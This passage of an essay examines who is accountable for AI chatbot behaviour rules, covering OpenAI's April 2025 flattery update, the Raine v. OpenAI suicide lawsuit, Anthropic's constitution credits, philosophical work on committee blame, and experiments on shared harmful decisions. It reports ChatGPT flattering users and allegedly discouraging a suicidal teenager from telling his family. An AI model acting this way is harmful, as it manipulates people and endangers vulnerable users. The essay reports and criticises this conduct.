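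The promise of explicit approval is the most useful for accountability because someone now has to approve the behaviour, whereas previously the doubters had to justify a delay. But OpenAI did not say who would give this approval or whether they would record their reasons. Georgetown Law also noted that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

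It matters who has this job. In October 2025 Turley told all employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. A head of product who has to approve the chatbot's personality and also meet a target like that has a reason to trust a favourable user trial. Naming a decision owner would at least make such a conflict visible.

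### The self-harm rules in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about ending his life. The flattery update came out two weeks later, so it played no part in his death. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In October they amended their claim to argue that the company had twice weakened its rules on self-harm.

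The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that from 2022 the rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. It alleges that on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced this rule with instructions to give users "a space" to "feel heard and understood", not to change or quit the conversation, and not to encourage or enable self-harm. It also alleges that on 12 February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content, and instead told the model to take extra care in risky situations and try to prevent imminent harm.

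OpenAI publishes dated versions of the Model Spec, so anyone can compare the wording before and after a change. Nobody outside Meta could do this with the Content Risk Standards. But the dated versions don't show who proposed a change, who objected or why the approvers accepted it.

The parents say that OpenAI wanted to keep users talking. *News Alert* (2025), an unsigned summary that presents their side, says the new evidence turns a case about reckless indifference into one about intentional misconduct. The wording of the rules alone cannot prove this. A flat refusal may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to, so a careful drafter could have wanted the model to stay in the conversation for the user's sake. Telling the model both to stay and not to enable self-harm might reflect that concern, or it might be a compromise between a department that wanted longer conversations and one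 that wanted fewer risks. A written record of the reasons for the rules would help a court decide between these explanations.

OpenAI gave general reasons in public for the February version. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) emphasises intellectual freedom and the principle that no idea is off limits for discussion as long as the model is not causing significant harm. It does not mention suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had also run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules. Their views led to some changes, but OpenAI did not specify which ones.

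The effect of the February change on Adam is also unclear. According to the complaint, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. *News Alert* puts the share containing self-harm language at 1.6 per cent in January and 17 per cent in April. These increases fit the parents' theory, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more such messages under any rules. Training can also happen later than changes to the text, so to connect the new wording to particular replies, the court would need to know when OpenAI trained it into the model Adam was using.

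The two sides' accounts point to different people. If ChatGPT replied as its rules allowed, the parents should question whoever approved those rules. But after the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That would be a malfunction, which raises questions about testing and monitoring. Some of the alleged replies fit a malfunction better. ChatGPT reportedly discouraged Adam from telling his family about his intentions, which is difficult to reconcile with a rule about preventing imminent harm. Flawed rules and a malfunction could both have contributed.

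OpenAI's public reply, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), does not discuss the rule changes. The company expresses sympathy for the family and argues that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It says its court response includes "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and circumstances.

The case is unresolved. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge grouped it with 12 other lawsuits at the end of January 2026. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that a new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers in August to lead the plaintiffs' side. The group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit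 Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI maintains that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

That dispute has little to do with who approved the rules. The families could win by showing that the product was defective, without establishing who at OpenAI decided what. The names may still emerge, because the parties have to exchange evidence before trial and the Raines have sued ten employees they cannot yet identify.

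### Authorship and authority at Anthropic

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution ends with credits that list Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads the company's work on Claude's character, as its primary author. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, and Chris Olah drafted much of the material on Claude's nature and psychology. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, helped set the direction, and Holden Karnofsky gave feedback and helped coordinate the people who supported its release. The credits also list other contributors, including several Claude models.

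This is more than OpenAI or Meta offers. A journalist who wants to know why the constitution relies more on judgement than on rigid rules knows whom to ask, and Anthropic cannot plausibly say that nobody remembers where a harmful passage came from. An author with a public reputation also has a reason to write something they can defend, and a single main author can keep a long text coherent.

But the credits do not show who approved the text. Legislation is a useful comparison because in many countries professional drafters write the bills and legislators pass them. The drafters can explain why a clause is worded as it is, but voters who dislike the law rightly blame the legislators. Askell could be the primary author whether Askell made the final decision on every line of the constitution or executives insisted on passages that Askell opposed. The person with the power to refuse publication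 may not have written anything, so the credits would not need to name them.

The constitution does not state who may approve changes to it. It says that when the parties Claude answers to disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say, because current laws and norms make Anthropic responsible for training and overseeing Claude. It also refers to internal mechanisms intended to stop the company's official channels from training or using Claude harmfully. It makes the company responsible but does not name the people who run the decision-making processes or the people who could stop them, so it does not identify a decision owner.

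Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks from AI, is more specific about who approves changes. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a designated officer can propose changes, and the board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the board. A similar clause would add only a sentence or two to the constitution.

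Crediting an author can expose the wrong person to blame. Under Bovens's test, an accountable person must explain a decision and may face consequences for it. A named author is easy to identify, but may have no duty to explain the final text and no power to correct it. If Claude harmed someone by following the constitution, the public would probably turn to Askell first, even if others had made the decision that mattered.

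The table compares the three arrangements, as far as they are public.

| | Changes to the Model Spec | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed | Anyone at OpenAI may; unknown for the changes disputed in Raine | Engineers built the candidate versions; Turley oversaw the update | Askell as primary author, with named contributors |
| Who advised | Staff from at least eight functions, and members of the public | The Model Behavior team and other expert testers | Named and unnamed contributors |
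| Who could refuse | Unknown whether any one department has a veto | Failed safety tests could block it; testers' doubts could not | Not stated |
| Who signed | "Cross-functional stakeholders" | "We" | Not stated |
| What was recorded | Dated public texts; no public record of votes or objections | Two public explanations and reported discussions on Slack | The text, its general reasons and its credits |
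| Who bore consequences | OpenAI and Altman face lawsuits; no known penalty for any approver | OpenAI, through criticism and the withdrawal; no known penalty for any individual | Nothing public assigns consequences to an author or approver |

### The case for and against broad approval

Broad approval can catch more mistakes. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a harmful flaw in a rule. A single reviewer will usually miss it, but the chance that at least one of five will notice it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. The gain is largest when reviewers know different things. For example, the Model Behavior team noticed in conversation what the automated tests had missed.

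The calculation depends on people reading as carefully in a group as they would alone. If each of the five reviewers relaxes because four others are looking, and each one's chance of noticing a flaw falls to 10 per cent, the group will catch it only about 41 per cent of the time. One careful reviewer with a 50 per cent chance of noticing it would do better. Reviewers also lose their independence when they all work from the same summary, because they will all miss whatever it leaves out.

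Noticing a flaw is useless if nobody acts on it, as the April launch showed. One remedy is to give every department a veto, but this would also block some good changes. OpenAI lists eight functions that take part in revising the Model Spec. If each wrongly vetoed one good change in 20, independently of the others, together they would block about a third of all good changes, including some safety improvements. A company that wants to revise its rules several times a year will be tempted to let objections lapse informally, and nobody will be able to tell afterwards who had the power to insist on them.

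Another argument for involving many people is political. A manager under pressure to raise usage will find it harder to weaken a rule quietly if the legal and safety departments must see the change. Involving many people also preserves knowledge when some of them leave.

However, a text that many people must accept can become vague. OpenAI recognises this danger and wants the Model Spec to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". When a deadline is near, approvers have an incentive to hide their disagreements. A phrase such as "take extra care" lets each department assume that its own view prevailed.

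Most of the benefits of broad approval come from wide consultation, which does not require sharing the final decision. The main exception is protection against a bad decision-maker, which advice alone cannot provide. A company could keep that protection by giving a veto to one or two departments responsible for a specific subject, such as child safety, and requiring them to explain any refusal. Other departments would advise in writing. Under this arrangement, someone at OpenAI would have had to explain in writing in April 2025, before the launch, why the trial users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts.

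## Can a committee be to blame when no member is

In its account of the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI wrote "we decided". Taken literally, this means a group made the decision, and it may be a mistake to look for one person behind it. Some philosophers defend this reading and add that a group can be to blame for a harm even when none of its members is. Others think blame always belongs to particular people, however hard they are to find. An invented committee makes these views easier to compare because the reader knows how everyone voted and why.

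### A rule that every member would reject

A company has a committee of an engineer, a doctor from the safety department and a lawyer to approve its chatbot's behaviour rules. Someone proposes a rule allowing the chatbot to write fasting plans of up to five days for any adult who asks. The committee must adopt a rule if it is lawful, harmless and workable (the model can follow it reliably), and must otherwise reject it. The members take a separate vote on each condition.

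| | Lawful? | Harmless? | Workable? | Should the rule pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lawyer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every question gets two votes to one in favour, so the committee adopts the rule. But if the chair had asked only whether to adopt it, all three members would have said no. Philosophers call this conflict the *discursive dilemma*. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) illustrates it with an older example about three judges in a contract case. Separate majorities agree that the defendant did the act, that the contract prohibited it and that the contract was valid, but each judge rejects a different one of these points and so thinks the defendant is not liable.

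A single vote on the whole rule would avoid this result, but the committee would then reject a rule that most members think lawful, most think harmless and most think workable. It could not give the proposer a reason that a majority accepted. A committee that has to justify its decisions therefore has some motive to vote on each question separately. In this case, though, separate votes let the other members overrule each specialist on the subject that specialist knew best, as when the engineer and the lawyer decided that five days without food was medically harmless.

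A user with diabetes then follows a five-day plan and collapses. Each member can truthfully say that they thought the rule should not pass.

### The case for blaming the group

List, building on joint work with the philosopher Philip Pettit, argues that an organised group can be responsible in its own right. List defines an agent as something that has beliefs about the world, has goals, and acts on both, and accepts that even a thermostat meets this undemanding definition. Companies and states meet it too, because economists and political scientists treat them as agents with aims and beliefs, and List thinks these researchers could not otherwise explain how companies and states behave. If scientists need a property to explain something, we have some reason to think the property is real.

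Responsibility requires more than agency. List adds three conditions:

- the agent can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and act on that judgement
- it has the information it needs to judge them, or reasonable access to it
- it has control over what it chooses.

A thermostat fails the first of these. The fasting committee seems to meet all three, since its procedure includes considering whether rules are harmless, it could have looked up the medical evidence, and it was free to say no. Pedestrians who injure each other in a freak stampede do not form an agent, and List thinks there may be nobody to blame for their injuries.

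On this view, members can also be responsible for their own actions, such as authorising a decision or designing the organisation, but their shares of responsibility need not add up to the group's. List compares the members to parts of a body. The cerebellum, for example, contributes to everything a person does, but the person is the one who acts.

Whether a group is responsible depends on whether it meets the conditions for responsibility. List rejects the argument that groups must be responsible because otherwise nobody would be, since some harms may unfortunately leave nobody to blame. List suggests that the law could require powerful organisations in high-stakes fields to show that they meet the conditions before they receive a licence. An AI company might then have to show that somebody in its approval process considers harm, can get the evidence and can stop a rule.

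### What individualists reply

Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, thought that talk of a group's beliefs was only a metaphor for what all or most of its members believe. The fasting committee doesn't fit this view easily, because it approved the rule even though no member thought it should.

A better individualist reply is that nine answers and a method for combining them fully explain the result, and that people gave the answers and chose the method. List agrees that a group's actions depend entirely on what its members do, but denies that this makes them the members' actions. The two sides disagree about whether individuals must bear the blame because their actions caused the result. Describing the committee in more detail can't settle this, because both sides already agree on what happened.

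Thompson doubts that much depends on whether a group can itself be to blame. A court can fine a company, and the public can condemn it, whether or not the company is a moral agent. Even if it is one, individuals will suffer the consequences and individual officials will have to make the changes. This seems right about penalties, but the question still matters to the injured user, who may want to know whether anyone did wrong or whether the injury was bad luck.

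In the fasting case, individualists can also point out that one particular mistake harmed the user. Two members declared the rule harmless, against the advice of the only doctor present. If they had no good reason for this, they are to blame, even though they opposed the rule on other grounds. The group alone would be to blame only if the two members had a good reason, such as a respected medical study that later turned out to be wrong. Even then, someone could ask why an engineer and a lawyer had a vote on whether the rule was harmless.

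### Five votes when three are enough

The company now adds a policy specialist and the head of product to the committee. It also replaces the three questions with a single vote on the whole rule, which passes if at least three of the five members approve. All five approve, so no single vote changes the outcome.

The ordinary test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. By that test, none of the five votes caused the rule to pass, which is absurd because nothing else caused it. Lawyers and philosophers have developed a weaker test called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A vote counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of votes actually cast that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that vote.

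The doctor's, engineer's and lawyer's votes are together enough to pass the rule. Without the doctor's vote, the other two are not enough, so the doctor's vote is a cause. The same reasoning works for the doctor's vote with those of any two of the other four members, so each member's vote belongs to six such sets. A vote against the rule would belong to none, so the test separates those who supported the rule from those who opposed it, even when the margin was wide.

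Being a cause of the outcome gives a member little reason to study a proposal carefully if their vote is unlikely to change it. Suppose each of the other members approves independently with probability 0.8. In a committee of five under majority rule, one member's vote decides the outcome if exactly two of the other four approve, which has a probability of 6 × 0.8² × 0.2², or about 15 per cent. If approval must be unanimous, the vote decides the outcome if all four others approve, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

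With nine members, a majority is five, so a vote is pivotal if exactly four of the other eight approve. If each approves independently with probability 0.8, the chance of this is 70 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2⁴, or about 5 per cent. If approval must be unanimous, a vote is pivotal when all eight others approve, and the chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent.

| Members | Chance of being pivotal under majority rule | Chance of being pivotal under unanimity |
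|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 41% |
| 9 | 5% | 17% |

Adding four people therefore cuts a member's chance of deciding the outcome by more than half under unanimity and by more than two-thirds under majority rule. These numbers assume that members vote independently, which they often don't on real committees. If the other members always voted alike, they would never split evenly, so a single vote could never decide the outcome under majority rule, but it would do so 80 per cent of the time under unanimity.

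Adding people to a committee does not by itself reduce the blame each member deserves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes an example by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, in which several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. If blame were a fixed quantity to be divided among them, each could reduce their share by inviting more friends to push. Zimmerman concludes that everyone who takes part is fully responsible, with exceptions such as people who were coerced. Joel Feinberg and others would blame ringleaders more than reluctant followers, but that difference depends on what each person did, not on how many people helped.

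### When nobody is responsible

A responsibility void is a harmful group outcome for which no individual member is morally responsible. Pettit thinks such voids are possible. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that this conclusion is too quick, and use game theory to examine who is responsible when an outcome depends on many people's choices. They hold that a person is responsible for an outcome if the person chose autonomously, acted in a way that was one of its causes by the NESS test, and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

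*Voids or Fragmentation*, a later paper by Braham and van Hees, explains what the last of these conditions requires. The person must have had another choice that would have made them less likely to contribute to the outcome, but they need not have been able to prevent it. All five members of the fasting committee meet this condition because each could have voted no. Even a member who was certain that the other four would approve could have avoided contributing to the outcome.

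The condition also affects the earlier vote on three questions. Each question passed by two to one, so the doctor could have defeated the rule by answering "no" to "Is it lawful?" as well. Braham and van Hees consider such strategic voting reasonable and conclude that the members are responsible. Pettit assumes that members ought to answer honestly, which leaves them with no acceptable way to block the rule.

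Pettit's assumption suits a committee on behaviour rules better. If the doctor calls a lawful rule unlawful to stop it, the company's records will contain a false legal opinion, and the next drafter may rely on it. The doctor can instead be honest, telling the others that the procedure is about to produce a rule nobody wants and asking for a vote on the rule as a whole. A member who notices the problem and keeps quiet has missed a reasonable opportunity to stop the rule.

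Other voids arise because people cannot coordinate. Braham and van Hees imagine two friends who have agreed to meet but forgot to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither is responsible, since neither had a choice that made failure less likely. Similarly, suppose two committee members each have time to check half of a rule's worked examples and cannot consult each other. Both check the first half, and a dangerous example in the second half gets through. If they really could not talk, neither is to blame for the gap. But whoever arranged the review could have assigned each of them a different half.

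Braham and van Hees think a committee is unlikely to cause harm for which no member is responsible, but they take such "responsibility voids" more seriously outside committees. If a procedure always leaves someone responsible, the people in it have a reason to prevent the same harm from happening again.

### When members answer for different things

Even when a procedure has no voids, responsibility can still be divided. Braham and van Hees call responsibility *fragmented* when the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. Their example is a university hiring committee, and the fasting committee is another possible example.

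The five members now choose between three drafts. The draft with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the vote of the head of product, who chairs the committee, decides.

| Draft | Longest fast | Tells users to see a doctor first? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five days | No | Head of product, engineer |
| B | Five days | Yes | Lawyer, policy specialist |
| C | One day | No | Doctor, who thinks users ignore such advice |

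Drafts A and B tie, and the head of product casts the deciding vote for A. A user who was never told to see a doctor collapses on the fourth day.

By Braham and van Hees's reasoning, the lawyer and the policy specialist are responsible for the length of the fast, because their votes helped a five-day draft win and they could have supported C. They are not responsible for the missing advice, because they voted to include it. The doctor is responsible for the missing advice but not for the length. The head of product and the engineer are responsible for both.

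The doctor might find this unfair, because avoiding any responsibility for the missing advice would have required voting for five-day fasts. Braham and van Hees recognise this drawback and compare it with the 2000 American presidential election. On their account, people in Florida and New Hampshire who voted for Ralph Nader were responsible for George W. Bush's victory, although most of them had views far from Bush's. Fragmentation also makes blame harder to compare, because someone has to judge whether the long fast or the missing advice was worse. Members who want to avoid blame can dispute that judgement indefinitely.

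A procedure avoids both problems if it is *complete*, meaning that it never produces a void, and *uniform*, meaning that everyone who is responsible for an outcome is always responsible for the same features of it. Braham and van Hees prove that when there are at least three possible outcomes, a procedure can be both complete and uniform only if it has a "dictator", someone who can bring about any of the outcomes whatever the others do.

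The theorem guarantees only that some combination of choices leads to a void or fragmentation, and a particular committee may never make those choices. It also treats every feature of an outcome as potentially relevant, including trivial ones. Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation, because they find voids more troubling and think dictators concentrate power and waste what other people know.

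In their sense, a decision owner who is free to adopt any of the three drafts is a dictator. The arrangement is milder than the word suggests, because the decision owner can still take advice and a board can dismiss them. The theorem assumes that everyone has the relevant knowledge, so it does not cover an adviser who conceals medical evidence. In that case, the adviser could be at fault and the decision owner blameless.

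Companies that prefer to vote can manage the fragmentation of responsibility by recording who supported which draft. If the minutes record only that "the committee approved draft A", an investigator cannot tell the lawyer's share of the responsibility from the engineer's.

### Excuses that committee members give

Thompson's two criteria for holding an official responsible are that the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and that they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Most excuses deny that one of these criteria is met. How strong an excuse is depends partly on how one describes the outcome. Perhaps nobody on the committee caused "the harm done by chatbots", but particular people caused the company to offer five-day fasts without consulting the doctor's evidence.

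"Someone else would have done it" is often true in organisations, where one employee can easily replace another. The head of product might say that any other head of product would have approved the fasting rule. Thompson objects that this excuse relies on someone else being responsible instead. That replacement could make the same excuse, and so could the next one, until nobody was responsible for something that people plainly did. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had there been no alternatives.

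Advisers who say "I only advised" are denying that they caused the decision, because somebody else made it. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on Thompson's 1980 article, carries a warning that it may be inaccurate. It reports that he accepts this excuse only in some cases and that an adviser's blame depends on how much influence they had. That is a sensible test. If the doctor had been an adviser and told the decision owner that five-day fasts were safe, the doctor would have caused the decision as surely as any voter. An adviser who gave a clear warning and was overruled has a good defence. The OpenAI testers who told the people deciding on the April 2025 launch that something was off have the same defence, at least for that decision.

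A committee member who says "Legal had cleared it" is claiming to have relied on a specialist. People in organisations have to do this, and an engineer who accepts a lawyer's opinion on the law has usually done nothing wrong. But the excuse fails when the harm is outside what the lawyer checked. A lawyer who checked the fasting rule against consumer law has not assessed its risk to diabetics. The excuse also fails when the person relying on the opinion withheld facts that the lawyer needed, or kept asking different lawyers until one agreed.

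"I was outvoted" is the best of these excuses when the committee simply votes for or against a rule, because a vote against the rule did not help it pass. But it excuses only the vote, not what the member did before or after it. A doctor who voted no may have failed to show the others the evidence, or may later have helped write the training examples. Being outvoted on one question is also a weaker excuse than having opposed the whole rule. The lawyer in the first version of the committee was outvoted on whether the rule was legal, but cast one of the two votes that declared it harmless.

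Thompson does not accept ignorance as an excuse when people were negligent or deliberately avoided finding out. They can be responsible without having foreseen the exact event, if they should have known that a mistake of that kind was likely. Any competent reviewer of a fasting rule should have expected that some users would have diabetes or an eating disorder, even though nobody on the committee could have predicted which user would collapse. Thompson adds that the standard should depend on how much is at stake, so reviewers of medical advice have to check more carefully than reviewers of jokes.

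Officials also say that they "had no choice". Thompson takes them to mean that they disliked all their options, and they rarely mean that anyone forced them. He borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must either throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship, and who is still responsible for choosing between the two. A reviewer under pressure to approve the rule by Friday may be unable to move the deadline, but could still refuse, or approve only one-day fasts until someone has read the evidence.

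Rejecting bad excuses lets us assign much of the responsibility to individuals, but Thompson does not think we can assign all of it this way. In a large disaster, the harm can seem out of proportion to the individual mistakes, even taken together. A leader may then "take responsibility". Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that such leaders, at least in politics, typically suffer few consequences, and that the gesture often ends the search for others at fault.

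### Responsibility for how the process works

Thompson fills this remaining gap with *design responsibility*, meaning responsibility for how an organisation's decision process is built and repaired. In the fasting case, somebody decided that an engineer and a lawyer could outvote a doctor on a medical question. They may have had no reason to expect trouble at first. But once a user has collapsed, anyone who understands the defect and has the power to fix it can be blamed for leaving it in place.

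The search for the people who designed a faulty process soon runs into the problem of many hands again. There may have been no one who both noticed the faults and had the power to correct them. Thompson therefore wants organisations to appoint specific people to oversee the process and to make or recommend changes. If it fails again in a way they should have prevented, it will be clear who is answerable. He admits that it is ironic to solve the problem of many hands by adding more hands, but these people would have precisely defined duties.

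Investigators have to find out who did what, even if they do not intend to punish anyone. Thompson criticises the commission that examined the attacks of 11 September 2001 for avoiding individual blame. It reported that "information was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it. Readers could not tell whether an official had been careless and should be replaced, or whether the job itself made sharing difficult and should be changed.

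Thompson requires overseers to be independent and knowledgeable. These requirements mirror his second criterion for individuals, because pressure partly compels a person and a lack of information leaves them ignorant. Conflicting duties can undermine independence even when nobody takes bribes. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, one American agency had to both promote offshore drilling and regulate its safety. Even honest officials would have struggled to do both, and the government later split the agency into three.

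The two requirements are also in tension. People learn how an organisation really works by spending years in it and making friends who tell them things. An employee who knows which objections never reach the committee may not want to embarrass the colleagues who told them. An outsider would not have that problem but might not know what to ask for.

Another difficulty is that overseers need overseers of their own, who need overseers in turn, with no logical end. Thompson suggests two ways to limit this regress. One is to have bodies of equal rank with different tasks, such as a citizens' council alongside an expert regulator of oil drilling. The other is to give the higher body a narrower job than the one below it. His example of the second is a proposed board that would have chosen which agency rated each new bond of a certain type. Banks had been choosing and paying the agencies that rated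 their own products. The board would have stopped them from shopping for a good rating, without repeating the ratings itself. The US Senate adopted the proposal, but Congress dropped it from the final law.

An overseer of the fasting committee could work in the same way. They would check that members cannot simply outvote a doctor's objection on a medical question, that members see the evidence, and that the minutes record individual votes, rather than vote again on whether users may fast for five days. This takes less work than repeating the decision, but it does not end the regress. An overseer who reports only to executives who want rules approved quickly is not independent, so somebody outside that group must be able to question the overseer.

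### Blaming the model

An AI company and its committee can both blame the model, an option most committees don't have. They could do so if, for example, the chatbot gave someone a ten-day fasting plan when the rule allowed only five days.

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that this explanation hides the people who shaped the model. Its judgement comes from those who produced its training data, those who ranked its replies and those who wrote its guiding principles, while others set the thresholds that determine which safeguards it has. Singhal borrows the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a speed bump, which is an engineer's instruction to slow down that keeps working after the engineer has gone home. Similarly, a rater's preference for confident answers can keep affecting a chatbot's replies years after the rater has left.

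Singhal's argument reverses Madeleine Elish's better-known idea of the *moral crumple zone*, in which human operators are blamed for the failures of automated systems they had little control over, and this protects the system's reputation. Singhal thinks AI models now protect people in the same way, because the model absorbs the blame "in explanation if not in law". The company then responds with a new safeguard or a revised constitution, and the people whose decisions led to the failure are left out of the record. To prevent this, Singhal wants incident reports to cover who decided, as well as what the model did.

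An enormous number of people influence a model, including people who wrote web pages about fasting. Thompson's criteria exclude most of them, because they had no idea that their words would train a chatbot. Singhal also accepts that people should answer according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. In the ten-day case, that points to whoever wrote the instructions for raters, whoever chose the tests and whoever approved the launch.

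Singhal acknowledges that training can produce behaviour that none of its contributors anticipated. This is a harder problem, because if nobody could have foreseen the behaviour, there may be nobody to blame. But the people who approve a launch rarely need to predict a specific reply. They know that models sometimes break their rules, so they should ask how often this model exceeded five days in tests.

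List sees no conceptual reason why future robots could not meet the conditions for responsibility. But even if models became agents in the full sense and deserved some blame, the committee would deserve no less, if Zimmerman is right that blame is not a fixed quantity. In the same way, one more person pushing the boulder would not have excused the others.

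## What experiments show about shared decisions

Experiments can show whether people behave worse when they share a decision and whom others then blame, though not how much blame a committee member deserves. In most of these experiments, students in a laboratory make choices that determine their own pay and can leave someone else worse off.

### Choosing harm alone and in groups

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly undergraduates, €10 each to let a mouse die. The participants first watched a video of gas killing four mice. Then 124 of them decided alone. If they took the money, the researchers gassed one healthy young mouse, and if they refused, the mouse lived. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others in their group were choosing. Each again received €10 for choosing to kill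 and nothing for refusing, but if even one member chose to kill, the researchers gassed all eight of the group's mice.

Of the people deciding alone, 46.0 per cent took the money. In groups 58.6 per cent did, and every group lost all its mice. (Laboratories had bred the mice and would otherwise have killed them all, so the experiment actually saved some. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

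A group member could save the mice only if the other seven all refused. Suppose someone would give up €40 to save the mice. Refusing costs that person €10 for certain, so it is worth doing only if they see at least a one in four chance that everyone else will refuse. The participants' answers fit this reasoning, since those who thought their choice was less likely to matter took the money more often. About half put the chance at 10 per cent or less. Even that was optimistic, because with 41.4 per cent refusing, the chance that seven people all refuse is about 0.2 per cent. But 17.9 per cent of those who were certain they could not save the mice still turned down the money, so some people did not reason this way.

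The difference between 46.0 and 58.6 per cent is modest, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 4 per cent of the time. But the group members were deciding about eight mice instead of one, which should have made them more reluctant. Falk and colleagues estimate that 8.9 per cent of people deciding alone would kill eight mice for €10, though this depends on their model of how people weigh money against harm.

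They also repeated the experiment with 481 new participants and a different harm. Each person could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 if all eight gave, and otherwise nothing. Some groups decided simultaneously, while members of others chose in turn and could see the earlier choices. Each group then unexpectedly faced the same decision again.

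| Share choosing the money | Alone | Group, all at once | Group, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 46.0% | 58.6% | Not tested |
| Charity, first round | 39.7% | 58.3% | 72.1% |
| Charity, second round | About 40% | 70.8% | 86.3% |

The groups became more selfish with experience, but the people deciding alone hardly changed. When members chose in turn, about 95 per cent of those who saw that someone had already taken the money in the first round took it too.

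In all these groups, one selfish choice was enough to do the harm, whereas in a company where every department has a veto, one refusal is enough to prevent it. Falk and colleagues did not test vetoes, but their explanation implies that people with a veto should behave better than the participants did. Their result applies more directly to a product team that can take a rejected proposal from one manager to the next until somebody says yes, because each manager can reasonably think that refusing will achieve nothing.

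### Handing the decision to someone else

A person who wants a harmful outcome can also let someone else choose it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether this protects them from blame. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with a decider, a partner and two recipients. The decider could give everyone five points, worth 3 Swiss francs each, or take nine, give the partner nine and give each recipient one. The decider could also pass the choice to the partner, who gained just as much from the unequal split. One recipient could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others, and the researchers used these deductions to measure blame.

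| Who or what chose the unequal split | Points taken from the decider | Points taken from the partner |
|---|---|---|
| The decider | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The partner, after the decider passed on the choice | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, in a separate version | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Deciders seem to have expected this, since 56 per cent passed on the choice when recipients could punish, but only 17 per cent did when recipients could not. Deciders who delegated could expect to earn 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the equal split and 4.73 for the unequal one.

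Blaming an intermediary makes some sense when the intermediary was free to be fair. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013), the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Deciders who used the intermediary still escaped some punishment, and the intermediary was punished more than when the decider chose directly. An executive who asks engineers to pick between two harmful versions of a chatbot might escape some punishment in the same way.

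Delegating does not always shift blame. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame*, either the decider or a spokesperson announced an unfair split. Recipients punished both of them more when the spokesperson announced it, which the researchers attribute to how the spokespeople delivered the news. In *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), participants read about an oil spill in which one company made the decisions about a faulty rig and another installed it, and they held the first company more responsible. People therefore seem to blame whoever made the choice, so a manager can shift blame by delegating the choice itself, but not simply by delegating the work or the announcement.

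### Whom people blame for a vote

Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014), in *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, put 144 students into groups of three voters and three recipients. The voters voted one after another, and the majority decided between five points for everyone and a split that gave each voter nine points and each recipient one. The recipients saw every vote, and one of them could pay a point to take up to seven points away from the voters.

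When the unequal split won, the voter who cast the deciding vote lost 2.12 points on average. Those who had supported it earlier lost 1.72, those who supported it after it had already won lost 0.86, and those who opposed it lost 0.15. Some voters avoided casting the deciding vote. Of the 43 who always chose the unequal split when they voted last and the result was still open, nine voted against it when they voted second and could have settled it, leaving the last voter to take the blame.

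The extra blame for the deciding vote is small, and later studies give it mixed support. Kraus (2023), in *An experimental study on responsibility attribution in sequential decision-making*, ran a version with one split preselected as the default and found no extra punishment for the deciding voter. Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues (2024), in *Blame and praise*, used groups of five voters and five recipients, with 180 participants in all. The deciding voter lost 1.52 points, compared with 1.18 for the first supporter of the unfair split and 0.99 for the second. But the difference disappeared when recipients could reward voters as well as punish them.

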